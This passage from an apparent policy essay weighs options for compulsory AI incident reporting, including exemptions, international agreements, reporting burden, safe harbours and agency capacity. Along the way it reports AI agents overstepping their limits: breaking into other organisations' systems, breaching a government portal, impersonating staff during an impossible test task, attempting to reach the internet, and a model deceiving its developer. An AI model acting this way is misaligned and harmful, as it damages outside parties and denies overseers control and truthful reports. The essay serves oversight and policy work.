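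A narrow amendment could keep the exemption but require a report whenever a test affects someone outside the company. A university group could then run its experiments as before, but under such a rule OpenAI would have had to report the break-in. The amendment would not cover a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone else, though the broader duty that GovAI wants could. Even a narrow amendment would take time, and companies might use the negotiations to seek wider exemptions.

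On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects, including disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the compulsory reporting that CLTR wants may be delayed.

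An agreement could still help when an AI company in one country harms people in another. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. A list of official contacts and an agreed deadline would have solved much of that problem, even without a treaty. Governments can also share reports. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows this with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

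### The case against wider duties

Some doubt that a law is the best place to start. In October, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, though neither had a legal duty to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each stayed honest because it was certain the other would publish. Epoch also proposed standards for testing firms, including consent beforehand and full reporting afterwards.

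That pressure works only if the victim knows what happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent them a tip, and Google did not tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until a newspaper asked nearly two months later, according to Fischer and Presta.

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, better security might prevent more harm than better reports. But Thallam also thinks Congress could set up a reporting system. The two measures complement each other, because someone has to find out which environments were faulty.

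A broader duty could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions more than 80 losses of control. If each of the five companies that SB 53 initially covered reported that many, Cal OES would receive about 400 short notices. A small team could read those, but there could be far more near misses. The federal definition helps by covering only "significant" actions, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report most events periodically and only the most severe ones quickly. An official might then read one quarterly table listing 60 blocked attempts to reach the internet and ask about the three that nearly succeeded.

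Duplication adds to the burden. According to Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), American companies already face 13 federal forms for cyber incidents, and only three of the 22 agencies involved accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments cannot merge such rules until they know which decisions the reports are meant to inform. One form with one deadline would suit neither police who might need to evacuate a building, and want a phone call within the hour, nor engineers studying a recurring flaw, who can wait a month but need the logs.

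A more serious concern is that if companies must report whatever their tests uncover, they can reduce the number of reports by testing less. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would help too, because it would make it harder for companies to avoid reports by not looking for problems.

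Safe harbours are meant to deal with companies' legal exposure, but an agency can usually promise only that it will not take action itself. If a federal regulator agreed not to punish a company that reported a break-in, California's attorney general and the victim could still sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but EconoTimes reports that it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews the Act, it would not necessarily cover a report that a model had lied to its developer, which might not involve a cyber threat.

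Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulation could shield companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A shield that also covered the incident itself would go too far, because it could leave Hugging Face to pay for the damage that OpenAI's agents caused. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues also proposed a kind of bond, which companies would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith.

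Companies may also worry about who reads the reports. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate AI companies, which should make it easier for them to share information with it. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

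These changes will achieve little without people to read the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They propose that states share more with the federal government and rely partly on outside auditors. But a federal system could take years to build. Congress ordered compulsory reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and companies were still waiting for the details in September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).
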